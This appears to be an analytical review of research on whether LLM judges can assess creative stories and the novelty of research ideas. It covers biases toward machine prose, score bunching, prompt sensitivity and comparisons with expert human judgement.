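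Evidence from other judges suggests that the problem is not confined to Llama. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 short literary texts in Persian, many only a sentence long. People had written half of the texts and GPT-3.5 the other half. The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman's) between the seven judges and five human annotators:

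| Quality | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did moderately well at scoring originality but were almost useless at scoring attractiveness, the closest of these qualities to artistic merit. Giving them scored examples, letting several models vote or having them debate did not consistently help. For originality, fluency and elaboration, simple formulas based on word statistics matched the human scores about as well as the best single judge did. Such formulas may work better on one-sentence texts than on stories, where Tutone and colleagues found them weak.

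### Preference for machine prose

Llama, the judge in Tutone and colleagues' study, favoured machine prose in general. They call this bias "self-preference", but Llama had not written any of the stories. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias outside fiction, in a comparison of literature reviews by people and by AI systems. The paper used Elo scores, which rank competitors by their wins and losses, as in chess. Experts ranked the human reviews first, but an LLM judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for reviews by GPT-5.2.

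Many readers also prefer machine stories. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the machine story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings. By contrast, the experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the *New Yorker* story first of four in 89% of cases. The two studies used different writers and models, so the gap is not due only to the difference between ordinary readers and experts. Still, a model that scores machine stories higher may match popular taste but not expert judgement.

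In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in a task with no machine-written prose. Ten LLMs each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and settings, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave higher average scores to their own selections, but this advantage shrank to 0.003 points once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied. This result fits the idea that judges respond to a style of prose, but doesn't prove it.

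Authorship labels can bias a judge even where the content does not. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the four rated qualities when told it was their own than when told it was another language model's. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that AI judges marked down literary passages labelled "AI-generated" more than people did. A benchmark should therefore hide authorship from its judge, but this does not remove the preference for machine prose, which Tutone and colleagues found even with authorship hidden.

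Another possible explanation is that LLMs favor predictable writing. Post-training, which uses example answers and human preferences to turn a raw model into an assistant, is known to make the model's own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether it also makes the model favor predictable writing when judging. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of post-training. As expected, the models' stories became more predictable. Surprise per token, measured by a model from the other family, fell by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr.

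The model at each stage also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. For each judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted this equation:

P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

Surprise is measured as the logarithm of perplexity. A negative *b* means that the judge tends to choose the more predictable of two equally long stories, so *b* should fall if post-training makes judges favor predictability. When the question was which story was "better", *b* fell only from −0.057 to −0.069 for OLMo-2 and rose from +0.024 to +0.076 for Zephyr. The preference for the predictable story did not grow by as much as one percentage point in any trained judge, though the data don't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

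This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect in these two model families, but the result may not hold for much larger judges. It also doesn't contradict Tutone and colleagues' findings, because the experiment included no human stories and no judge was given stories from its own model family.

Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and failed. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable but also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. A judge that gives unpredictable stories lower scores may therefore be correctly penalizing incoherence.

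### Bunched scores, length and position

Bunched scores are a separate problem from bias. Llama gave every machine story the top mark on six of the eleven qualities, so the five models that wrote them would have tied on a benchmark using those scores. Bunching also hides how large a bias is. For creativity, the judge scored machine stories only 0.10 points higher than human ones, almost the same as the volunteers' 0.11, but human stories already averaged 4.90, so 0.10 was the largest lead possible. For novelty, where the judge used more of the scale, the lead was 0.70 points, against 0.15 among the volunteers.

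Some models vary their scores much less than others. Of the ten models that Chae and colleagues tested as judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each put at least 81% of their ratings for every quality on two neighbouring scores. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, varied their scores enough to distinguish between selections.

Language model judges may also treat length and detail as creativity. Llama's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and not at all with those for surprise. The volunteers' creativity scores were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity.

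In the small models that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested, post-training increased the preference for longer stories when the models were asked which story was "more creative". This preference, *c* in their equation, rose from 0.005 to 0.108 for OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. But when the question was which story was "better", post-training made OLMo-2 favour the shorter one more.

Post-training also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the stories. For OLMo-2, swapping the two stories changed the probability of choosing a given story by an average of 0.15 before post-training and 0.37 after. Researchers can cancel much of this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the answers. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer story may be better developed.

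### The word "creative"

Before interpreting any judge's preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether it could tell a story from nonsense. They paired intact stories with copies in which the same words appeared in random order, and asked which of the two was "more creative" or "better". The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story. The base model is the one before post-training, and the other rows follow the order of training:

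| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final model | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training (final) | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly chose whichever text came first, so they scored close to 50%. After training on example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual", regardless of quality, which would mean it applied the originality condition of the standard definition but not the effectiveness condition.

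Larger judges may well pass this test. But even for small judges, asking "which is better?" instead is only a partial solution, because a competent, conventional story can be better than an original one. A benchmark that makes this change has a more dependable judge of quality but no longer measures creativity.

### Evidence in favour of LLM judges

LLM judges do well when the question is narrow. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people and an LLM label 100 samples for properties such as genre, style, tone, completeness and whether they followed the prompt. The LLM agreed with the people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as the people agreed with one another (91.6%). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, but they suggest that an LLM judge can be useful for checking properties readers can easily identify.

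Evidence is mixed on whether language models can predict which piece of writing people prefer overall. Fein and colleagues found that their best judge not trained on preference data predicted Reddit votes with 73% accuracy, and they conclude that such judges are a workable substitute when there is no preference data to train one. But the fourteen LLM judges in *Beyond Correctness* averaged 53.9% accuracy on its writing preferences, barely above chance, with large differences between genres.

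*Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) is the most favourable study of creativity itself. It used 30 works, and professionals in the creative industries had produced each one in 15 minutes. Ten were drawings made from given shapes, ten were calculations leading from 27 to 6, and ten were stories containing ten given words, such as "cow" and "forgive". Four people with experience in creative fields had rated the works from 1 to 10: two master's students writing about creativity and innovation management, a postdoctoral economist and a professional artist. ChatGPT 5.2 rated each work 20 times in separate sessions.

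Addis and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's), which is high when *k* raters' scores rise and fall together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of each rater's scores / variance of the raters' total scores)

| Task | Alpha among four people | Alpha among 20 ChatGPT runs | Rank correlation, ChatGPT average and human average |
|---|---|---|---|
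| Drawing | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.72 | 0.977 | 0.54 |
| Verbal | 0.63 | 0.999 | 0.55 |

Addis and colleagues also replaced each of the four human judges in turn with ChatGPT. On the verbal task, using ChatGPT's most typical run, alpha for the mixed panels ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the all-human panel. ChatGPT therefore fitted into the panel about as well as a human judge did. The result for drawings is impressive, but the verbal result is less certain because, with only ten stories, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with anything from no relation to a very close one. People made all the works, so the study could not detect a preference for machine prose.

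The alpha of 0.999 is not evidence that the scores are valid, because alpha is calculated only from the raters' own scores, without any outside standard. If 20 runs give identical scores, each with variance *v*, their total has a variance of 20² × *v* = 400*v*, so alpha is 20/19 × (1 − 20*v*/400*v*) = 1, whether the scores are perceptive or absurd. Twenty runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 independent judges.

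For example, the four people gave one of the ten stories an average of 7, which tied it for second place. ChatGPT gave the same story a 4 in all 20 runs and ranked it ninth. More runs would probably have produced the same score.

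## Can a language model judge whether a research idea is new?

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use LLM judges to score the output or decide which ideas to keep. But several studies from 2026 found that these judges often disagree with experts, and that rewording the question can reverse a judge's verdict. This is despite the fact that novelty might seem easier to judge in a research idea than in a story, since the idea can be compared with the published literature, most of which is searchable, and the quality of the prose hardly matters.

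### What the task demands

*Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) divides an expert reviewer's assessment of novelty into three stages: working out what the paper contributes, finding and summarising related work, and comparing the two. Suppose a paper proposes to predict crop failures from satellite images and farmers' text messages. The closest precedent may be a paper about floods that uses different vocabulary, and a reviewer who misses it will think an old idea is new. Even after finding it, the reviewer has to decide whether moving the method from floods to crops is routine or solves a problem that nobody knew how to approach.

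A search can't settle that last question, because nearly every idea has some precedent and differs from it in some way. Schopf and Färber (2026) also point out in *Is this Idea Novel?* that a new combination of known elements can count as novel, so finding every element of an idea in earlier papers doesn't prove that the idea is old.

### Novelty labels from peer reviews

To test a judge of novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty experts have already agreed on. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, took them from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. An LLM extracted passages in which reviewers explicitly affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages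 and agreed with the LLM's reading of 47.

A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. Lower-novelty papers met the opposite conditions. This produced 154 novel and 145 lower-novelty ideas, each consisting of the paper's abstract without the experimental results. The two groups should be easy to tell apart, since papers that divided their reviewers were excluded. They also differ in overall quality, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising strong papers.

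Sternlicht and colleagues added 154 machine-written ideas. To produce each one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea, with no access to the literature and no chance to revise. They then paired each idea with a novel human idea from the same area and assumed the human one was more novel.

The judges were three Claude and three GPT models whose training data ended before the conference's submission deadline, so they could not have learned the reviewers' verdicts. Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

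### The effect of rewording the question

The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against giving credit for trivial combinations of known methods. Two of the alternatives were much shorter. The "reviewer prompt" told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. The "plain prompt" left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the idea labelled as more novel, with ties counted as errors:

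| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and machine idea, standard prompt | Human and machine idea, reviewer prompt | Human and machine idea, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
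| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Removing the reviewers from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by 52.6 points. Its verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%). Ties account for at most 19 of these changes, so GPT-5.4 switched from one idea to the other in at least 67 pairs. GPT-5.4 is therefore an unstable judge, even if some of the labels are wrong.

The same change lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 6 points, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another. Testing on human papers alone can also be misleading. On pairs of human ideas, switching from the reviewer prompt to the plain one lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge on those pairs, but it was much less steady than Opus 4.6 when the test included machine-generated ideas.

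It is unclear why mentioning reviewers helps. It may make the judge respond to signs of a strong conference paper instead of signs of novelty. To check whether judges were reacting to prose style, Sternlicht and colleagues had an LLM rewrite every idea as a short plan stating its purpose and method. The gap between the two prompts grew, and GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% with the reviewer prompt and 22.1% with the plain one, which is far below chance. Prose style is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the content of a plan may still reveal whether it came from a person or a machine.

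Deleting the warnings about trivial combinations from the standard prompt made all six judges less accurate on pairs that included a machine-generated idea, but had little effect on most judges when both ideas came from humans. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that machine-generated ideas combine familiar methods more often than human ideas do. If so, judges tend to mistake such combinations for novelty without the warnings.

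Prompt wording also affects comparisons between two idea generators, a task researchers often give these judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared Claude Opus 4.5's ideas with its own, it preferred Opus's in 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the reviewer prompt. The equivalent percentage changed by at most 7.1 points for any GPT judge.

### Were the machine ideas really less novel?

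The accuracy figures for pairs with a machine idea depend on the assumption that the human idea is always more novel. A computer science professor with broad knowledge of AI tested this assumption by judging 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written each idea. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of these pairs wrong, so they were the most likely to include a machine idea that really was more novel. It had got the other five right.

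The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the machine ideas novel. One machine idea was to model how sounds and images in a video influence each other over time. The professor called it a "generic shallow combination" and pointed to an earlier paper with more than 3,000 citations. The check took about five hours, or ten minutes per pair.

This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, because the check focused on the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. But the check relied on one person, who may have recognised some machine ideas by their style. The assumption is also plausible only for weak generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old and had only one attempt at each idea, so the result doesn't show that stronger systems don't produce original ideas.

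### Search, longer reasoning and specialised judges

Judges may fail because they don't know the literature, so Sternlicht and colleagues gave them the abstracts of five related papers for each idea. This improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with low effort.

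The researchers examined ten pointwise yes-or-no tests in which adding the abstracts had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In one, the idea combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 described the ingredients as known but judged the combination new, as the reviewers had. When the abstracts included an earlier paper on each ingredient, it judged the idea not new, calling it "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

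The opposite error also occurred. One machine-generated idea was to learn representations of taste and smell from their links with images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first rejected it as a broad mixture of known components, but accepted it as novel after seeing the abstracts of five papers, none of which covered the whole idea. It had in effect treated those abstracts as the entire literature. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

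A more thorough search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. However, all searches excluded papers published after 1 March 2025, about six months before the conference deadline. This kept judges from finding early copies of the submissions, but it also hid any precedents from those months.

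Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two specialised judges. One was the Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. It retrieves papers, filters and ranks them, and then compares the idea with the most relevant ones. The other judge comes from the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and searches repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel". On human ideas only, with Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the Idea Novelty Checker scored 56 out of 100 and the AI Scientist's judge scored 65. A simple prompt with low reasoning effort scored 74, and cost about a twelfth as much as the Idea Novelty Checker and a thirty-second as much as the AI Scientist's judge. Shahid is also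 an author of the Ai2 study, so the Idea Novelty Checker's low score did not come from a competing group.

### Research questions

A full research idea includes a method, and a judge may confuse the method's promise with its novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) avoided this by testing judges on research questions alone. To build RQ-Bench, they used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers had tried to answer. Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five questions of their own.

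Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases. When they saw all the questions together, the share rose to 49.1%.

Two experts in the relevant fields then compared 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best ones, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each evaluator found one question less obvious than the other:

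| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

One of the earlier papers introduced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and the Japanese board game shogi. GPT-5.5's question was how to adapt the program to a special rule of shogi. The later paper's question was how to use the same kind of search to train language models to reason. Both experts chose the later paper's question, and both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

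Part of the judges' preference may come from the study comparing the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, the best of the five would win 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Gemini's figure was 82%. Ties would lower the expected figure, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Selection also can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions, since it should have helped GPT-5.5.

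The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs. Given how often each of them chose each answer, this is a kappa of only about 0.21. Kappa between an expert and an LLM judge was even lower, at 0.03 to 0.06. The experts' overall preference is therefore clearer than their verdict on any particular question.

### Asking about narrowness

The experts said that many machine-written questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. Embedding similarity did not detect this. By one measure, the authors' questions were slightly closer to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's were (0.61 against 0.59), so a novelty score based on embedding distance would have ranked GPT-5.5's questions slightly higher.

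Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the LLM judges how much each question depended on the method, data or results of a particular earlier paper. The judges now favoured the authors' questions, rating them less dependent in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. The question they rated less dependent was also the one Expert 1 considered less obvious in 72–76% of pairs, compared with 22–28% agreement when the judges had rated non-obviousness itself. For Expert 2, agreement rose from 34–40% to 46–50%.

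But a judge that always picked the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of pairs and Expert 2 in 56%. Asking the judges about narrowness corrected their general preference for machine questions, but it did not clearly help them recognise the pairs in which the experts did not pick the authors' question.

The narrowness of the machine questions also came partly from the prompt, which asked for specific questions and prohibited themes from outside the papers provided. After Sinhahajari and colleagues removed these instructions, the broadest of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five questions were, on average, as broad as the authors'. In a new set of 50 pairs, the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases, so narrowness can't have been the only weakness. Gemini's originality score for its own best questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90 after the change. It seems to have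 scored specific detail as originality, much as the Llama judge in the story study associated elaboration with creativity.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

An LLM judge can explain its verdict, and Schopf and Färber tested whether a convincing explanation is a reason to trust it. They used RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. They kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Seven LLMs read each test idea along with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, then gave a score and a justification.

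GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Guessing at random in the right proportions would give about 20, because the expected F1 for each category is roughly its share of the ideas, and the five shares average 20%. GPT-5's scores were off by an average of 0.93 points. The 277 test ideas included 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 in categories 1 to 5, so a judge that always answered 3 would have been closer:

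average error = (15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 ≈ 0.86

None of the seven models correctly identified a single idea in the lowest category. They mostly answered 3 or 4.

The justifications were much better than the scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' arguments about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its arguments lacked support in the material it had read. These figures may somewhat overstate its performance, because an LLM condensed the reviewers' comments into the reference justifications and another LLM measured the overlap. GPT-5 also made many arguments that the reviewers had not, and making more arguments raises the chance of matching theirs.

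A judge can justify a wrong score well because the same facts can support different scores. Suppose an idea connects two known methods in a way nobody has tried. One reviewer may give it a 2 because the connection is routine, and another a 4 because it is ingenious. Both would mention the known methods and the new connection, so a judge that listed these facts would match either reviewer's arguments, whatever score it gave. The hard part is deciding how much each fact matters, and counting shared arguments doesn't test that. *NovBench*, which contains 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, grades written novelty evaluations on relevance, correctness, coverage and clarity, but an evaluation can be relevant, thorough and clear and still reach the wrong conclusion.

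In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) propose another explanation, which is that models form a more accurate judgement than they output and then default to a safe middle score. They tested six more models on RINoBench, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Most of these models also avoided extreme scores, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1.

Their remedy has three steps. The model first reasons about the idea without giving a number. A simple classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, then predicts the novelty category from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers that represent what the model has processed so far. Finally, a description of the predicted category is added to the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it. The justification therefore plays no part in choosing the category, and the model can write one for whatever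 category the classifier supplies.

Across nine open models, this method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% relative to the best competing approach, but the resulting scores were still only 20.0 to 25.2. Some models became better at recognising ideas in the lowest and highest categories. The method also beat fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on the same labelled ideas, so access to those labels can't be the only reason for the gain.

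The evidence that models' hidden states contain the right answer even when their output doesn't is much weaker, since even the improved scores are close to the 20 expected from random guessing. The classifier averaged about 20 when it read the hidden state at the very start of the reasoning and about 22 when it read it at the end. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.4.

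## Why does it take people years to learn to judge creative work?

A professor who rejected machine-written research ideas in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues based one objection on an earlier paper the professor knew. People acquire this kind of knowledge by reading, watching or making a great deal of work in one field. Several studies show that people with such practice judge creative work differently from people without it. How many years of practice they need is much less certain.

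### What practice supplies

The classic account of good judgement in the arts is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but he thought some people's responses deserve more trust than others'. His standard is the joint verdict of good critics, people with good sense and fine perception who have practised judging art, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice.

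Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at both until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found inside. Hume thought practice sharpens this kind of perception in the arts. A newcomer to a kind of art gets a confused impression and can say only whether the whole is pleasing, but an experienced critic notices the parts and what each contributes.

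Comparison requires a critic to remember many other works. Hume remarks that even the crudest painting has some bright colour that will impress a person who has never seen anything better. Freedom from prejudice means ignoring whether the author is a friend or an enemy, and judging a work made for another age or country from the viewpoint of its intended audience. To do that, a critic has to learn what that audience knew and expected.

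Surprise depends on the same knowledge. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the narrator turns out to be the murderer. This surprises readers who have learned from other detective stories to trust the narrator. Someone who has never read a detective story has no such expectation, and someone who has read a dozen imitations may suspect the narrator from the first page.

A critic also has to learn to tell which departures from convention succeed. Reading only published books is probably a poor way to learn this, because editors have already rejected most of the failures. Teachers and literary agents, who made up more than half of the judging panel in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, read many manuscripts that don't work.

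### The same features in different categories

The philosopher Kendall Walton explained in *Categories of Art* (1970) why critics need to know what kind of work they are judging. He distinguished three roles a feature can play in a category. A standard feature is normal for works in the category, such as the flatness of a painting. A variable feature differs from work to work within the category, such as a painting's colours. A contra-standard feature tends to disqualify a work from the category, such as a three-dimensional object sticking out of the canvas.

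Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded in relief, some with jagged peaks and others with rolling hills. For people in this society, the colours and shapes are standard and the surface is variable. They would perceive Picasso's flat version in the category of guernicas rather than paintings, so it might strike them as cold or lifeless, while viewers familiar with painting find it violent and dynamic.

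Fiction works similarly. Plain sentences are standard in a minimalist short story, so a single ornate adjective stands out. In a Victorian novel, the same plain sentences might suggest that the narrator is numb with grief. A text metric gives a passage the same score in both settings unless somebody changes the reference set.

Walton also argued that people have to learn to perceive works in the right category, usually by encountering many examples, and that being told the category isn't enough. If the philosopher Frank Sibley was right that no rules determine when a term such as "delicate" applies, critics must learn such terms from examples too.

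### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists use expert judgement in the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). The technique is based on her definition of a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", where appropriate observers are people familiar with the field.

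The researcher gives everyone the same open-ended task, such as making a collage from a fixed set of materials, and recruits judges with experience in the field. Each judge works alone and sees the works in a different random order. The researcher asks the judges to rate creativity by their own sense of it, without giving them a definition or criteria. They rate the works relative to one another instead of against an absolute standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings just reflect neatness. Finally, the researcher calculates how well the judges agree. If agreement is high, each work's creativity score is the average of its ratings.

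The technique doesn't require a definition of creativity, but its ratings are relative, which makes it awkward for benchmarks. A 4 among children's collages doesn't mean the same as a 4 among collages by art students. So when a new AI system is added to a benchmark, experts have to judge its stories alongside some of the earlier ones instead of scoring them separately on the old scale.

### Experts and novices on poems and stories

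Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried using non-experts instead. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.2, so one group's ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other's.

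The novices also agreed poorly with one another, but this probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because averaging over many people removes most of the noise. If any two raters correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If *r* were just 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, ten raters would have a reliability of 0.53, but 106 raters would reach 0.92. A large group of novices can therefore produce a stable score that still differs from the experts' score.

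For stories, however, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), by Kaufman, Baer and Jason Cole, found a correlation of about 0.7 between novices' and experts' ratings, so each group's ratings accounted for about half of the variation in the other's. This may be because few adults read much poetry. Nearly everyone has taken in thousands of stories through books, films and television, so a "novice" judge of stories may already have years of practice.

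In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues also tested "quasi-experts", who had more experience than novices but no recognised standing in the field. They were suitable judges of short stories, but the results were mixed when engineering quasi-experts judged mousetrap designs. How much expertise a judge needs therefore seems to depend on the field.

### Stories by sixty people and sixty language models

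The correlation of about 0.7 came from stories written by people and may not hold for machine-written ones. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 people and 60 LLMs to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", but avoid the obvious plot, here stamping and sending a letter. Each participant wrote four stories, and 431 remained after the researchers removed unusable ones. The people were British residents who were not professional writers.

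Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the experts and rated all 431 stories. Ninety-six non-experts rated a subset of 273 stories, with five ratings per story. Three LLMs (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) also rated every story. The average ratings out of 5 were:

| Quality | Experts, human stories | Experts, machine stories | Non-experts, human stories | Non-experts, machine stories | LLM judges, human stories | LLM judges, machine stories |
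|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts preferred the human stories on every quality, while the non-experts and the LLM judges preferred the machine stories. No group separated the four qualities very clearly. Correlations between the qualities ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 for the experts and from 0.92 to 0.99 for the LLM judges, so a story's "surprise" score closely tracked its "effectiveness" score.

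Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that expert ratings generally coincide with automatic metrics. This holds for the group averages, since the human stories also scored higher on novelty, surprise and diversity. But when they used six metrics together to predict the experts' creativity ratings, nearly all the predictive power came from semantic diversity, the average embedding distance between a story and the others written for the same three words. Its coefficient was 0.56, compared with 0.09 for surprise and −0.03 for novelty, which was indistinguishable from zero.

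The weak result for novelty may be due to its formula:

novelty = 2 × | D(story) − D(all stories) |

*D* is the average embedding distance between the main words in a text. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a story whose words are unusually similar in meaning gets as high a novelty score as one whose words are unusually different.

Non-experts' creativity ratings rose with the number of different words in a story (0.37) and fell with semantic diversity (−0.32) and novelty (−0.20). The LLM judges showed the same pattern. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that "complexity creates the illusion of being more creative to the untrained eye". This could explain why non-experts' ratings came much closer to experts' in the 2009 study. Among human amateurs, the writers with the richest vocabulary may often have the best ideas, which would make vocabulary a useful clue. LLMs, however, produce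 rich vocabulary whether or not the idea is good.

However, the experts also read far more stories during the experiment, 431 each compared with about 14 for each non-expert. The phrase "in the heart of", followed by "the" or "a", occurred 53 times in the machine stories. The experts saw every instance, but a typical non-expert would have seen only one or two and had no reason to find the phrase stale. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore have come from a few days of comparing stories, not from earlier practice.

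The experts may also have been prejudiced in Hume's sense. Nobody told them who wrote the stories, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time and could have marked down those they recognised as machine-written. But recognition alone doesn't produce lower scores, because the non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories. The study also departed from Amabile's procedure by giving all the human raters definitions of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness.

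### How long does the learning take?

These studies are direct evidence that people with different amounts of experience judge differently, but only indirect evidence that experience causes the difference, because people who already judge well may be more likely to become writers or editors. A stronger study would follow the same people through years of training, or randomly assign some people to read widely and test everyone before and after.

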